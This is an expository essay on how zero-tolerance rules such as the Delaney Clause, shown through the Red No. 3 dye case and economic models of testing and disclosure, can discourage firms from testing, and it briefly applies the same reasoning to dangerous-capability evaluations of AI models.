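# Incentives to avoid testing and detection under zero-tolerance safety rules

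## What a zero-tolerance rule is and what a test can show

A zero-tolerance rule forbids a product or activity once someone finds a specified hazard in it, however small the risk. The best-known example is a United States law against food additives that cause cancer. Legislators write such rules to remove hazards, but the rules can also discourage companies from looking for them, because the company that sells a product often pays for its tests, and one bad result can get the product banned. The company may run no test, choose a test that is unlikely to find anything, or fail to report hazards it already knows about.

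The strength of the incentive to avoid testing and detection depends on the wording of the rule, who can order a test, and what the test can detect. Food and chemical companies have been subject to zero-tolerance rules for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may come to face the same incentive if they would have to stop work after a test found dangerous abilities in their models.

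### Hazard, risk and the Delaney Clause

Hazard is a substance's capacity to cause harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how large the harm is in actual use. Bleach is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard and on the kitchen floor, but it poses less risk to a toddler when it is locked away. A regulator who assesses risk can allow a hazardous substance in small amounts or in uses that expose few people, but a zero-tolerance rule does not permit this.

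The United States Congress wrote a rule of this kind into food law in 1958. It is called the Delaney Clause, after James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led an investigation of chemicals in food. Under its central provision, no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" when a person or an animal ingests it, or in other tests appropriate for judging the safety of food additives. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses additives, may not approve such an additive.

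According to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the committee in charge of the bill had reported it without the clause, and Delaney persuaded the committee to add it in the two weeks or so before the House debate. The FDA had objected that the bill already kept out unsafe additives and did not need to single out cancer. Supporters answered that medical science could not establish a safe dose of any substance that causes cancer, so zero was the only defensible limit.

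*Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (Merrill, 1978), by a former chief counsel of FDA, divides the agency's decision under the clause into two steps. FDA's scientists can use judgment in deciding whether a substance induces cancer, because the law does not define "induce", "cancer" or an "appropriate" test. Once they decide that it does, they have no discretion. They cannot consider the dose or the additive's benefits, and they must give evidence from rats as much weight as evidence from people. Courts have refused to let FDA make an exception for tiny risks.

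The scope of the clause is narrower than its wording suggests. Congress put it into the law on food additives in 1958, repeated it for colours in 1960 and for drugs given to farm animals in 1968. It does not reach natural constituents of food or pollutants such as mercury. Nor does it reach ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, such as sugar and salt, or substances that the government had sanctioned before 1958, although colours enjoy neither of these two exemptions. The result, Merrill argued, was that FDA treated similar risks very differently. The agency estimated that a daily can of soft drink sweetened with saccharin would add between zero and 40 cases of bladder cancer per 100,000 people, and it moved in 1977 to ban saccharin. It put the cancer risk from aflatoxin, a mould poison that it tolerated at low levels in peanut products, at 240 to 1,100 per 100,000. (Congress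 stepped in to keep saccharin on the market.)

By Merrill's count, FDA banned 14 food constituents between the early 1950s and 1977 because they caused cancer in laboratory animals, but it expressly invoked the Delaney Clause for only three of them. The clause is still in force. In November 2026, FDA used it to withdraw permission for the solvent methylene chloride in inks that mark fruit and vegetables, effective January 11, 2027 (FDA, 2026).

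### Red No. 3

The history of the food dye Red No. 3 shows how strict the clause is and how slowly it can operate. The dye, also known as erythrosine, colours sweets, icing and some medicines cherry-red, and American food makers have used it since at least 1907. When Congress tightened the law on colours in 1960, it let dyes already in use stay on sale under provisional listings while manufacturers gathered evidence of safety. In 1969 FDA permanently listed Red No. 3 for food and for drugs that people swallow, but its use in cosmetics and in drugs for the skin remained provisional.

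By 1976 FDA had lost confidence in the older animal studies of such dyes. Many had used 25 animals per group, but the agency now recommended at least 50. In some, too few animals had lived to a meaningful age, or pathologists had examined too few tissues. The older studies of Red No. 3 had found no tumours attributable to the dye. According to FDA's *Color Additives; Denial of Petition for Listing of FD&C Red No. 3* (1990), the agency required new long-term studies of 31 colours in 1977 as a condition of continued provisional listing. The dye makers' trade association paid for the new studies of Red No. 3.

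The association's contract laboratory exposed rats to the dye from before birth and for up to 28 months afterwards. Benign thyroid tumours developed in 15 of the 69 males whose diet was 4 percent dye, compared with 1 of 69 males in the comparison group. The association saw no significant effect at lower doses, but FDA found significantly more thyroid tumours in males at every dose, down to 0.1 percent of the diet, in its own microscopic examination. The association had sent both sets of rat data to the agency by October 1982. In December 1983 an outside scientific panel called the evidence of cancer convincing.

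FDA took six more years to act. The manufacturers no longer disputed that the rats had tumours, but they argued about the cause. They first blamed excess iodide from the dye. When a further study did not support that idea, they proposed that large doses disrupted the rats' thyroid hormones, which would imply that a low enough dose was safe. FDA convened panels, waited for studies and postponed the expiry of the provisional listing more than twenty times between 1977 and 1989. One panel could not settle the mechanism, but it thought an indirect one more likely and judged that any cancers in people would be too few for a study to observe. Henkel, in an article for FDA, gave the agency's estimate of the risk as about 1 in 100,000 over a 70-year lifetime, but FDA still ended the cosmetic and skin-drug uses in 1990.

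The permanent listing for food survived for another 35 years. FDA said in 1992 that it wanted to revoke the listing but did not, citing a lack of resources, according to KFF Health News. *Red 3*, by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that campaigned for the ban, instead attributes the delay to pressure from maraschino cherry producers. Both explanations may be true. In 2022 CSPI and other groups petitioned FDA to apply the clause, relying on rat studies that the manufacturers had paid for about forty years earlier.

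FDA granted the petition in January 2025 and gave food makers until January 15, 2027 to remove the dye, and makers of swallowed drugs until January 18, 2028 (FDA, 2025). It later asked food companies to remove it sooner, according to The People's Pharmacy.

FDA concluded in its Federal Register order (2025) that the dye met the ordinary safety standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and that the rat tumours were of limited relevance to humans. The heaviest consumers took in an estimated 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while rats showed no related hormonal effect at 35.8 milligrams, roughly 140 times as much. FDA still revoked the listing because the clause left it no discretion. It said that negative results in female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs could not outweigh the positive ones in male rats.

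If clean results cannot cancel a positive one, a company with an approved product has little to gain from another cancer study and may lose the product because of it. The makers of Red No. 3 still paid for the study that produced the positive result for their dye, because FDA would otherwise have let its provisional listing lapse. A zero-tolerance rule discourages testing, but a separate rule that requires tests to keep a listing can outweigh that incentive.

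### What sets a rule off

A rule's trigger is the fact that makes its consequence apply. The trigger largely determines who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses when evidence is missing.

Under a finding rule, a product stays on sale until someone finds a hazard in it. The regulator bears the burden of proof, and a company that runs no tests can keep selling the product.

A clearance rule reverses this. Nobody may sell the product until it has passed a test, so a company has to test in order to sell. But it also has reason to prefer a test that its product will pass.

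Under a knowledge rule, the consequence depends on what the company itself knows. One example is a duty to tell the government about any danger the company discovers. The company can avoid this duty by not looking for dangers, unless another rule requires it to look.

The Delaney Clause combines a finding rule with a clearance rule, because Congress placed it inside a licensing law. Before 1958, as Merrill noted, FDA could not make manufacturers test the safety of food ingredients. The 1958 law forbade the agency to approve an additive unless the evidence established that the proposed use was safe, and the Delaney Clause is a proviso to that requirement. A company therefore gains nothing by leaving a new additive untested, because FDA cannot approve it without safety data. FDA also cannot approve it if it is found to cause cancer. Once an additive is approved and on the market, the clause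 operates as a finding rule.

For decades, Red No. 3 had only provisional permission for use in cosmetics, while its food listing had no expiry date. FDA could require new studies before extending the provisional permission. When the last extension ran out in 1990, the agency had to decide, and it ruled against the manufacturers because they had not proved their case. The law set no deadline for banning an approved additive that later turned out to cause cancer, so the rat studies that led FDA to end the cosmetic uses did not affect the food uses until outsiders filed a petition.

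### What a test can show

A test can give a false negative, which is a clean result for a hazardous product, or a false positive, which is a finding of hazard where there is none. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a hazard that is present, so a test with 80 percent sensitivity misses one hazardous product in five.

A test's detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that it can reliably distinguish from none. A clean result does not rule out a smaller amount. In practice, a law that forbids any trace of a substance can be enforced only against traces that the approved method can detect. Congress wrote this standard into an exception to the Delaney Clause for animal drugs. As methods improve, a product that used to pass can start to fail although nothing in it has changed.

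Much of the arithmetic of testing comes down to one formula. Suppose that a hazard shows itself with probability *q* on each try, and that the tries are independent of one another. The probability that one try misses it is 1 − *q*, and the probability that *n* tries all miss it is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

The sensitivity of the whole series is 1 minus this number. A "try" may be one animal in a feeding study, one sample from a batch of meat or one attempt to get an AI model to do something dangerous. The table gives the chance that every try misses.

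| Chance that the hazard shows on one try (*q*) | 25 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.4% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 20 | 28% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 95% | 61% |

A simple calculation illustrates FDA's complaint about groups of 25 animals. If a dye gave tumours to 1 animal in 20, a group of 25 would show no tumours more than a quarter of the time, and a group of 50 would show none 8 percent of the time. If the dye gave tumours to only 1 animal in 1,000, either group would almost certainly show none. Yet a cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 would be serious in a food that millions of people eat.

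Real feeding studies are less likely to detect a risk than the formula suggests, because animals also get tumours for other reasons. One of the 69 male rats that ate no Red No. 3 had a benign thyroid tumour, so a single tumour in the treated group would not have shown that the dye caused it. Researchers need enough extra cases to rule out chance, which takes more animals.

They can also raise *q*. Toxicologists do this by feeding laboratory animals very large doses, which helps make up for the animals' short lives and the small groups. Critics reply that a huge dose may cause cancer through a mechanism that ordinary doses don't trigger, and some members of Congress ridiculed the rat studies on that ground during the saccharin dispute. The objection is reasonable as a point about risk, but it is much weaker under the Delaney Clause, where the question is whether the substance can induce cancer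 in an animal at all.

Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions are independent, so that each has a fresh chance of success. The laboratory that tested Red No. 3 in rats also fed it to mice, with 60 animals of each sex at each dose, and found no harmful effect. If the dye does not cause tumours in mice, *q* in mice is zero, so the choice of species determined the result, and ten thousand mice would have shown no more than sixty.

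False positives build up in the same way. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. If a substance is harmless, a study that makes 20 independent comparisons, say of different organs, will then produce at least one false positive 64 percent of the time. FDA's scientists can discount such a result before they make a finding, but a company that expects any positive result to lead to a ban may still see each extra comparison as a risk to its product. Red No. 3 does cause cancer in male rats, so those tumours were not a false positive, but FDA doubted that the dye posed a risk to people.

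### Three ways to avoid a finding

The formula also helps distinguish the forms of avoidance. If a company runs no test, *n* is zero and the chance of missing the hazard is 100 percent. If it runs a weak test, with few animals, low doses or a species that does not react, *n* or *q* is small and the company gets a clean result it can show to others. Better test methods remedy only this form of avoidance. If the company withholds a finding, the test has worked but the result does not reach the regulator or the public.

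For AI models, the counterpart of the feeding study is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon. Elicitation means using prompting, tools, training and repeated tries to bring out the most the model can do in such a test. A developer who puts little effort into elicitation lowers *q*, *n* or both.

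## When a firm gains by not testing

A firm deciding whether to test a product it already sells for a hazard must weigh two possible losses. If the test finds the hazard, the regulator bans the product and the firm loses the future profit from it. If the firm does not test and the product is hazardous, the firm may later have to pay for lawsuits, recalls and damage to its reputation. A simple model shows when the firm does better by not testing, and how far its interest differs from society's.

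### The decision model

Suppose the product would earn the firm *V* and is hazardous with probability *p*. If the firm sells a hazardous product, it later pays *L*, and society bears a total harm of *H*, which includes *L*. A test costs *c* and has sensitivity *s*. For now, assume the test gives no false positives and every positive result leads to a ban.

Without a test, the firm expects to earn *V* − *pL*. If it tests, it pays *c*, and with probability *ps* the product is hazardous and the test detects this. The firm then loses *V* but avoids *L*. In all other cases the test makes no difference beyond its cost. Testing therefore changes the firm's expected profit by

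*ps*(*L* − *V*) − *c*

This can be positive only if *L* is larger than *V*. In other words, the firm will test voluntarily only if it expects a hazardous product to cost it more later than the product's whole value. Society also loses *V* when the regulator bans the product, but it avoids *H*, so its expected gain from the test is

*ps*(*H* − *V*) − *c*

(This treats the firm's profit as the product's only benefit. If customers would miss the product too, society gains less.)

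Suppose *V* = 100, *p* = 0.1, *s* = 0.8, *L* = 60, *H* = 500 and *c* = 1, with monetary amounts in millions of dollars. Without testing, the firm earns 94 on average, which is 100 minus an expected liability of 6. Testing lowers the firm's average earnings by 4.2, to 89.8, but leaves society better off by 31.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Firm's gain from testing | Society's gain from testing |
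|---|---|---|
| None | −4.2 | 31 |
| The test is free | −3.2 | 32 |
| The firm later pays for all the harm (*L* = 500) | 31 | 31 |
| The test has a sensitivity of only 20 percent | −1.8 | 7 |
| 5 percent of safe products test positive | −8.7 | 26.5 |
| A repair costing 20 replaces the ban | 2.2 | 37.4 |

The cost of the test is only a small part of the firm's loss, so the firm still would not test if the government offered to pay for it. The firm would choose to test only if *L* rose above 112.5.

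In the last row, the firm can spend *M* = 20 to remove the harm and keep selling. A positive result now costs it *M* instead of *V*, and its gain from testing is *ps*(*L* − *M*) − *c*, or 2.2. The firm therefore tests voluntarily, although its product, its liability and the test have not changed. Society also gains more than it would from a ban, because it keeps a useful product.

A law can make the test compulsory but let the firm choose which test to run. If *V* exceeds *L*, the firm prefers the lowest sensitivity that the law allows, even when a better test costs no more. In the example, raising sensitivity by ten percentage points costs the firm 0.4 and benefits society by 4. When a repair replaces the ban, the same increase is worth 0.4 to the firm, so it prefers the better test.

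False positives add a further loss. If a safe product tests positive with probability *f*, the firm loses a safe product in (1 − *p*)*f* of cases, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*fV*. With *f* at 5 percent, this cost is 4.5, which is more than the firm loses through correct findings. Even a firm that is sure its product is safe has this reason not to test. False positives also make a weak test more attractive if the more sensitive test produces more of them. They do less damage when a positive result leads to a repair, because an unnecessary repair costs 20, compared with 100 for an unnecessary ban.

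These figures are averages, and a cautious firm may be more reluctant to test than they suggest. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), a mathematical study of approval tests, notes that most companies are averse to risk in some form. In the example, the firm's worst outcome is a profit of 40 without a test and a loss of 1 with one. Caution could instead make the firm more willing to test if it feared a lawsuit much larger than 60.

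The firm's reluctance to test does not always hurt society, because a zero-tolerance rule also bans products whose *H* is small. If *H* were 20 instead of 500, society would lose 7.4 from a test followed by a ban. Red No. 3 may be such a case.

This analysis applies to a product that can stay on sale untested. If a clearance rule requires a test before sale, the firm expects 89.8 from testing and zero from not testing, so it runs the test, though it still prefers a weak test.

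### Four premises

The argument that firms will avoid testing has four premises, each of which can be false: finding a hazard brings the firm a heavy loss, the firm controls the testing, others bear much of the harm, and nobody else is likely to find the hazard soon.

*V*, the firm's loss from a ban, depends on the firm's alternatives, so it isn't the same as the product's total sales. A maker of sweets that can switch from Red No. 3 to another dye loses only the cost of switching, while a company that makes the dye loses a market. The loss also depends on when the firm tests. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, give the example of a company that worries a new product it is considering could injure customers, and can commission engineering studies or ask experts how to make it safer. At that stage a bad result may lead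 only to a redesign, so the company has good reason to test. A food dye is harder to redesign, because changing the molecule makes it a different dye.

Firms often have only partial control over testing. The manufacturers of Red No. 3 paid for the rat study, but FDA had demanded it and checked the results itself. But a legal requirement to test covers only what the regulator thought to include, and the manufacturer decides whether to investigate anything else. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) gives American rules for bicycles and mattresses as examples. Bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they did not have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

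Liability law is meant to hold firms responsible for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, a firm pays for that harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the economist Steven Shavell examined how the two rules affect a firm's decision to learn about its risks. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, the paper showed that strict liability leads to the socially best decision, while the result under negligence depends on details such as whether liability is based on the decision to become informed or only on the level of care. The model above gives the same result for strict liability, because when *L* equals *H*, the firm's formula is the same as society's.

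The clearest case of a firm that does not escape liability is one that uses explosives. If its blasting wrecks a house, it will find it hard to deny responsibility, and Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities like this. Cancer victims, by contrast, can rarely show what caused their illness. Courts have traditionally held a firm liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50 percent. Suppose a chemical raises the number of cancer cases in a region from 100 to 140. The chance that it caused any particular case is 40 in 140, or 29 percent, so the firm pays nothing for the 40 extra cases. Shavell concludes that such a firm has no motive to reduce the risk. If the chemical instead raised the number to 210, the firm would have to pay for every case, including the 100 that would have happened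 anyway. Courts have sometimes made firms pay in proportion to the probability. In the first example, the firm would pay 29 percent of each patient's losses, for a total roughly equal to the harm done. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that a firm that does not test also deprives victims of the evidence they would need to sue.

Liability also has gaps unrelated to causation. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell lists the chance that nobody will sue and the chance that the firm cannot pay in full. Inability to pay alone can remove the incentive to test. If a firm's only assets are the 100 it earned from the product, it cannot lose more than that later. *L* then cannot exceed *V*, and the firm will not test voluntarily however large *H* is.

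Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when insurance is available, information about risk can have negative value to a firm, even if it is free. A firm that does not know whether its activity is dangerous can insure at a premium based on the average risk. If it finds out, its costs will be either lower or higher, and a cautious firm may not want to take that gamble. Information also helps the firm choose the right precautions, so it may help or hurt the firm overall. Their analysis does not cover non-monetary penalties, which firms cannot insure against. A ban is arguably such a penalty, and insurance that covers lawsuits but not the loss of the product reduces *L* but leaves *V* unchanged.

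The last premise is that outsiders will not find the hazard soon. Suppose that if the firm sells a hazardous product, an outsider discovers the hazard with probability *r* before the product has earned anything, and the firm then loses *V* and still pays *L*. Avoiding the test therefore protects only (1 − *r*)*V*, and the gain from testing becomes *ps*(*L* − (1 − *r*)*V*) − *c*. In the numerical example, the firm would test if *r* were above 52.5 percent.

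Competitors may discover a violation that a firm has avoided testing for. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, observe that firms have an incentive to test each other's products, because evidence of a violation can get a rival's product blocked from sale. In their model, testing by the regulator crowds out testing by competitors and can reduce firms' efforts to comply. Relying on competitors works best with a moderate number of firms that each have a strong brand and high quality. It is unlikely to work for a hazard that all the competitors share. A manufacturer of Red No. 3 that proved the dye carcinogenic would have lost its own product as well as its rivals'.

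### What buyers infer from silence

In the model, the regulator learns the result of every test. If a firm can instead withhold a result, its decision also depends on how buyers interpret silence.

A standard argument in economics, called unraveling, implies that silence will not help the firm. It goes back to papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Suppose that products have risks spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that every firm knows its own product's risk and can prove it. If no firm disclosed its risk, buyers would assume a risk of 50, so firms with risks below 50 would gain by disclosing. Buyers would then realise that the remaining firms had risks between 50 and 100 and would assume 75, so firms with risks below 75 would disclose as well. This continues until only the worst firms are silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that concealment is unprofitable because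 the receiver, here the buyer, assumes the worst about anyone who conceals information.

The unraveling argument depends on buyers knowing that the firm has information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a line of research, starting with a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, in which a firm may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. A firm with a bad result can then pretend that it never tested, so unraveling fails.

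How much silence protects a firm depends on how many other firms test. Suppose 1,000 firms each sell a product with a 10 percent chance of being hazardous, and half of them test privately with a sensitivity of 80 percent. Of the 500 that test, 460 get a clean result and publish it, and 40 find a hazard and say nothing. Buyers see 540 silent firms, of which 90 sell a hazardous product: the 40 that know it and 50 that never tested. A buyer who reasons correctly puts the risk from a silent firm at 17 percent. This is higher than the 10 percent risk from an untested product, but far below the true risk from the 40 firms that know their products are hazardous. If 950 firms had tested, the buyer's estimate would be 64 percent, so silence is much more damaging to a firm when testing is normal.

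Unraveling can also fail because disclosure is expensive, as *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes, or because the audience has only a few options, which is the case *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) deals with. A buyer who can pay any price rewards every small improvement in the evidence, but a policymaker choosing among a few policies does not. If a regulator can only approve or ban, a firm gains nothing by proving that its product is better than approval requires, so the regulator may never learn how close the product is to the approval threshold.

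### The effect of a duty to disclose

Requiring firms to publish their test results can lead fewer of them to test. Polinsky and Shavell show this in a model where each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn how harmful it is. A firm gains less from testing when it must publish every result than when it can publish good news and hide bad news. A firm that does not test is also better off under mandatory disclosure, because buyers infer that it has no result to hide and assume an average level of harm.

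A numerical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the harm per buyer is either 0 or 8, with equal probability, and that the firm's profit is (10 − *h*)²/4 when buyers expect harm of *h*. (Such a formula follows from a straight-line demand curve.) The firm earns 25 if buyers expect no harm, 1 if they expect 8 and 9 if they expect the average of 4. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 13 on average and one that does not test earns 9, so a firm will pay up to 4 to test. If disclosure is voluntary and half the firms test, buyers expect harm of about 5.3 from a silent firm, so it earns about 5.4. A firm that tests earns 25 if it finds no harm and 5.4 if it finds harm and stays silent, or 15.2 on average, so a firm will pay up to 9.8 to test.

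Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they found no simple condition for when each is better. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything that firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more but publish only the favorable results. They add that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms test, but regulators know too little to do that. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference in their basic model, because firms compensate buyers for any harm and buyers therefore do not need to know the risk.

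Mandatory disclosure weakens the incentive to test because it makes the test worth less to the firm. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the test's value, before subtracting its cost, is still always positive, because a firm that learns bad news can change its price and keep selling. A ban removes that option, so a firm can be better off not testing even when the test is free.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1984; journal version 1985) considers tests that cost nothing, so a silent firm can't blame the expense of testing. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers know that the firm could have tested and hidden the result, so they are likely to assume the worst, and unraveling can start again. When disclosure is mandatory, silence is believable evidence that the firm has not tested, and a firm that fears a ban can take advantage of this by not testing. *Optimal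 disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* similarly argues that sellers with a duty to disclose can avoid liability either by disclosing what they learn or by not learning it.

More testing is not always better, however. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. A Harvard Law School summary gives the example of an owner who can hire a surveyor before selling an asset. If disclosure is voluntary, the owner can use a good report to raise the price and ignore a bad one, so the survey may be worth more to the owner than to society. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat show that this result depends on the buyer and seller starting with the same information. If the owner already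 knows more, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome. Manufacturers usually know more about their products than customers do, so this exception may be more relevant to product hazards.

Buyers can be worse off when they know whether a firm has tested. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) compares a seller who gathers evidence secretly with one who does so in public view. The seller would like to commit to learning nothing, and that commitment is credible when buyers can see whether the seller is gathering evidence. When they can't, and evidence is cheap enough, the seller is tempted to gather it anyway, which benefits buyers. In this model, buyers are always at least as well off when the gathering is secret. The result assumes that buyers draw the right conclusions from a seller's silence, which is hard for ordinary shoppers to do.

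*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that the risk of being sued for withholding bad news leads firms to disclose less of their good news. It still concludes that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

### Approval standards and the choice of test

More recent theory looks at firms that need a regulator's approval and choose what evidence to submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) uses the FDA's approval of drugs as its main example. A company decides whether to pay for a clinical trial based partly on what it already knows about the drug, so the standard of evidence affects which drugs get tested as well as which pass. A looser standard encourages more trials of unpromising drugs. Suppose approval would bring a company $1 billion and a trial costs $30 million. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing, the company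 expects to gain $20 million by running the trial. If the chance is 1 percent, it expects to lose $20 million and will not run it.

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), a company chooses how many patients to enrol in its drug trial. Each patient adds to the cost, but the company must produce statistically significant evidence that the drug works, so a company with a good drug has a reason to pay for a reasonably large trial. The incentive reverses when the study is meant to detect a hazard and the product passes unless the evidence of harm is significant, because a small study is both cheaper and less likely to detect harm. If the manufacturer instead had to show that the risk was below some limit, a small study would be of little use to it. For example, finding no tumours in 25 animals rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 11 percent.

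Sellers can also choose how much a test reveals. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study sellers who do not know the quality of what they are selling and can pay for a test. They find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a regulator could improve matters and reduce spending on tests by raising the standard for certification, which makes a test harder to pass. A zero-tolerance rule also increases the firm's loss from failing, and the model of the firm's decision suggests that this larger loss discourages testing.

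Some firms choose difficult tests. Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, consider a firm that can have a new product tested publicly before launch. Passing a tough test greatly improves consumers' opinion of the product, and failing one does only mild damage because consumers know that good products can fail it too. Failing a soft test does great damage. The firm can also adjust its price to the result. If failing a test leads to a ban, the firm loses the product however tough the test was, so neither consumers' understanding nor a lower price can help it, and a tough test is more likely to end in failure.

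The regulator can also respond to silence by ordering a test. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) analyses a decision-maker who can require tests but can also wait to see whether the other party tests voluntarily. Under some of its assumptions, the best policy is to require no test in the first period and to require one in the second only if the other party has reported no result. Under this policy, a firm that stays silent only delays the test.

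## Chemicals sold without safety tests

For decades, American companies could avoid finding hazards in most industrial chemicals, such as solvents, coatings and the ingredients of plastics, simply by not testing them. Unlike a zero-tolerance rule, the law on these chemicals lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical only if it poses an "unreasonable" risk, and a finding of hazard does not lead automatically to a ban. Companies still had a reason not to test, because bad results could lead to regulation, lawsuits and lost customers, while missing data had no such consequences. Industrial chemicals can therefore show whether companies avoid tests even when a ban is unlikely.

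### Why a manufacturer may prefer not to know

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argued that American liability law penalises safety research when the possible harm is an illness such as cancer, which appears years after exposure and has many possible causes.

To meet the courts' 50 percent standard, someone who sues over such an illness needs research showing that the product can cause it. Some courts insist on epidemiology, meaning studies of illness in groups of people. Plaintiffs can rarely pay for this research. Government laboratories do some of it, but slowly. By 1987 they had run animal cancer studies on 308 of the 594 substances that federal agencies had nominated, and each study took roughly six to eight years. Often only the manufacturer could realistically produce the evidence, so the lawsuit fails if the manufacturer does no research.

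A manufacturer that researches the safety of its product may give plaintiffs evidence they lacked. If the research finds harm and the company keeps selling the product, plaintiffs can also argue that it acted recklessly and ask for punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish. Research that finds no harm gives the company little protection. Some states excuse a company whose research matched the best knowledge of its time, but others do not, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. Even in a state that allows this defence, a court may decide that the research fell slightly short of the standard.

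Customers don't reward testing much either, because they tend to assume that products on sale are safe. Lyndon (1989), in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity*, observed that ignorance of a product's toxicity can be a commercial advantage. A company that tests its product and finds a problem competes with rivals whose products appear safe because nobody has tested them.

In Wagner's account, a test changes what the firm would later pay in lawsuits if it kept selling, whereas the model of the firm's decision assumed that it does not. Suppose that a hazardous product does $500 million of harm in total, half of it already done, and that future sales are worth $100 million to the company. With no research, victims have a 5 percent chance of proving their case, so the company expects to pay $25 million and comes out $75 million ahead. If the company's own study raises that chance to 50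 percent and it goes on selling, it expects to pay $250 million and ends up $150 million behind. If it instead withdraws the product, it prevents half the harm but earns nothing more, and it still expects to pay $125 million for the harm already done. Withdrawal is the better choice after the study, but it leaves the company $200 million worse off than if it had done no research.

This is also why Wagner rejected Shavell's conclusion that strict liability leads firms to learn the right amount about their risks. She argued that it depends on the false assumption that victims can get evidence from someone other than the manufacturer.

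Her argument is weaker for injuries that are easy to trace. A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, with very little safety research. Tens of thousands of women suffered serious injuries, including pelvic infections. Lawyers for the victims estimated that a recall in 1974 would have cost about $50 million. Robins instead spent nearly $500 million on settlements and legal bills and filed for bankruptcy.

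### Uncertainty that testing could remove

Wagner distinguished uncertainty that science cannot resolve from uncertainty that remains only because nobody has run the tests. She called the unresolvable kind "trans-scientific", a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg. For example, to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. Even then, they would not know whether people react as the animals do.

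Researchers could learn much of what is unknown about chemicals by testing them. They can find out at modest cost whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, and at greater cost whether rats that eat it for two years develop tumours. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, listed 33 laboratory tests that together give a rough picture of a chemical's dangers. It thought that as few as 11 could be enough where people have little exposure, and that one or two would do for a first screening. These tests can show which chemicals need closer study, though they cannot prove a chemical safe.

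Research can sometimes remove this kind of uncertainty quickly, as it did with toxic shock syndrome. In 1980 the Centers for Disease Control linked an outbreak of the disease to tampons. It asked the manufacturers for safety research and received almost none. It then ran a second study and within three or four weeks identified the cause as a bacterium that thrived when some women used tampons. One manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, had received about 150 of the more serious complaints since 1975. It had checked whether leftover tampons met its manufacturing specifications but had not studied whether using them was related to infection.

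Courts make plaintiffs bear the consequences of both kinds of uncertainty. Wagner proposed that a manufacturer that had skipped basic tests should instead have to disprove causation.

### How many chemicals lack data

The National Research Council also estimated how much was known about the chemicals on the American market. The table gives its 1984 estimates, as Wagner reproduces them.

| Category | Estimated number | Share with no toxicity information |
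|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 1,815 | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 3,350 | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 12,860 | 78% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 76% |
| Other chemicals, amount unknown | 21,752 | 82% |

Companies generally need approval to sell a new drug, pesticide or food additive, and these categories have the fewest gaps in safety testing. Cosmetics have more gaps, but not the most, even though American law did not require companies to test them before sale. One possible reason is that a customer who gets a rash from a cream knows what caused it.

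The survey relied on samples, and later authors describe its result for high-volume chemicals differently. Wagner reports that 78 percent had no toxicity information, while others report that 78 percent lacked "minimal" information.

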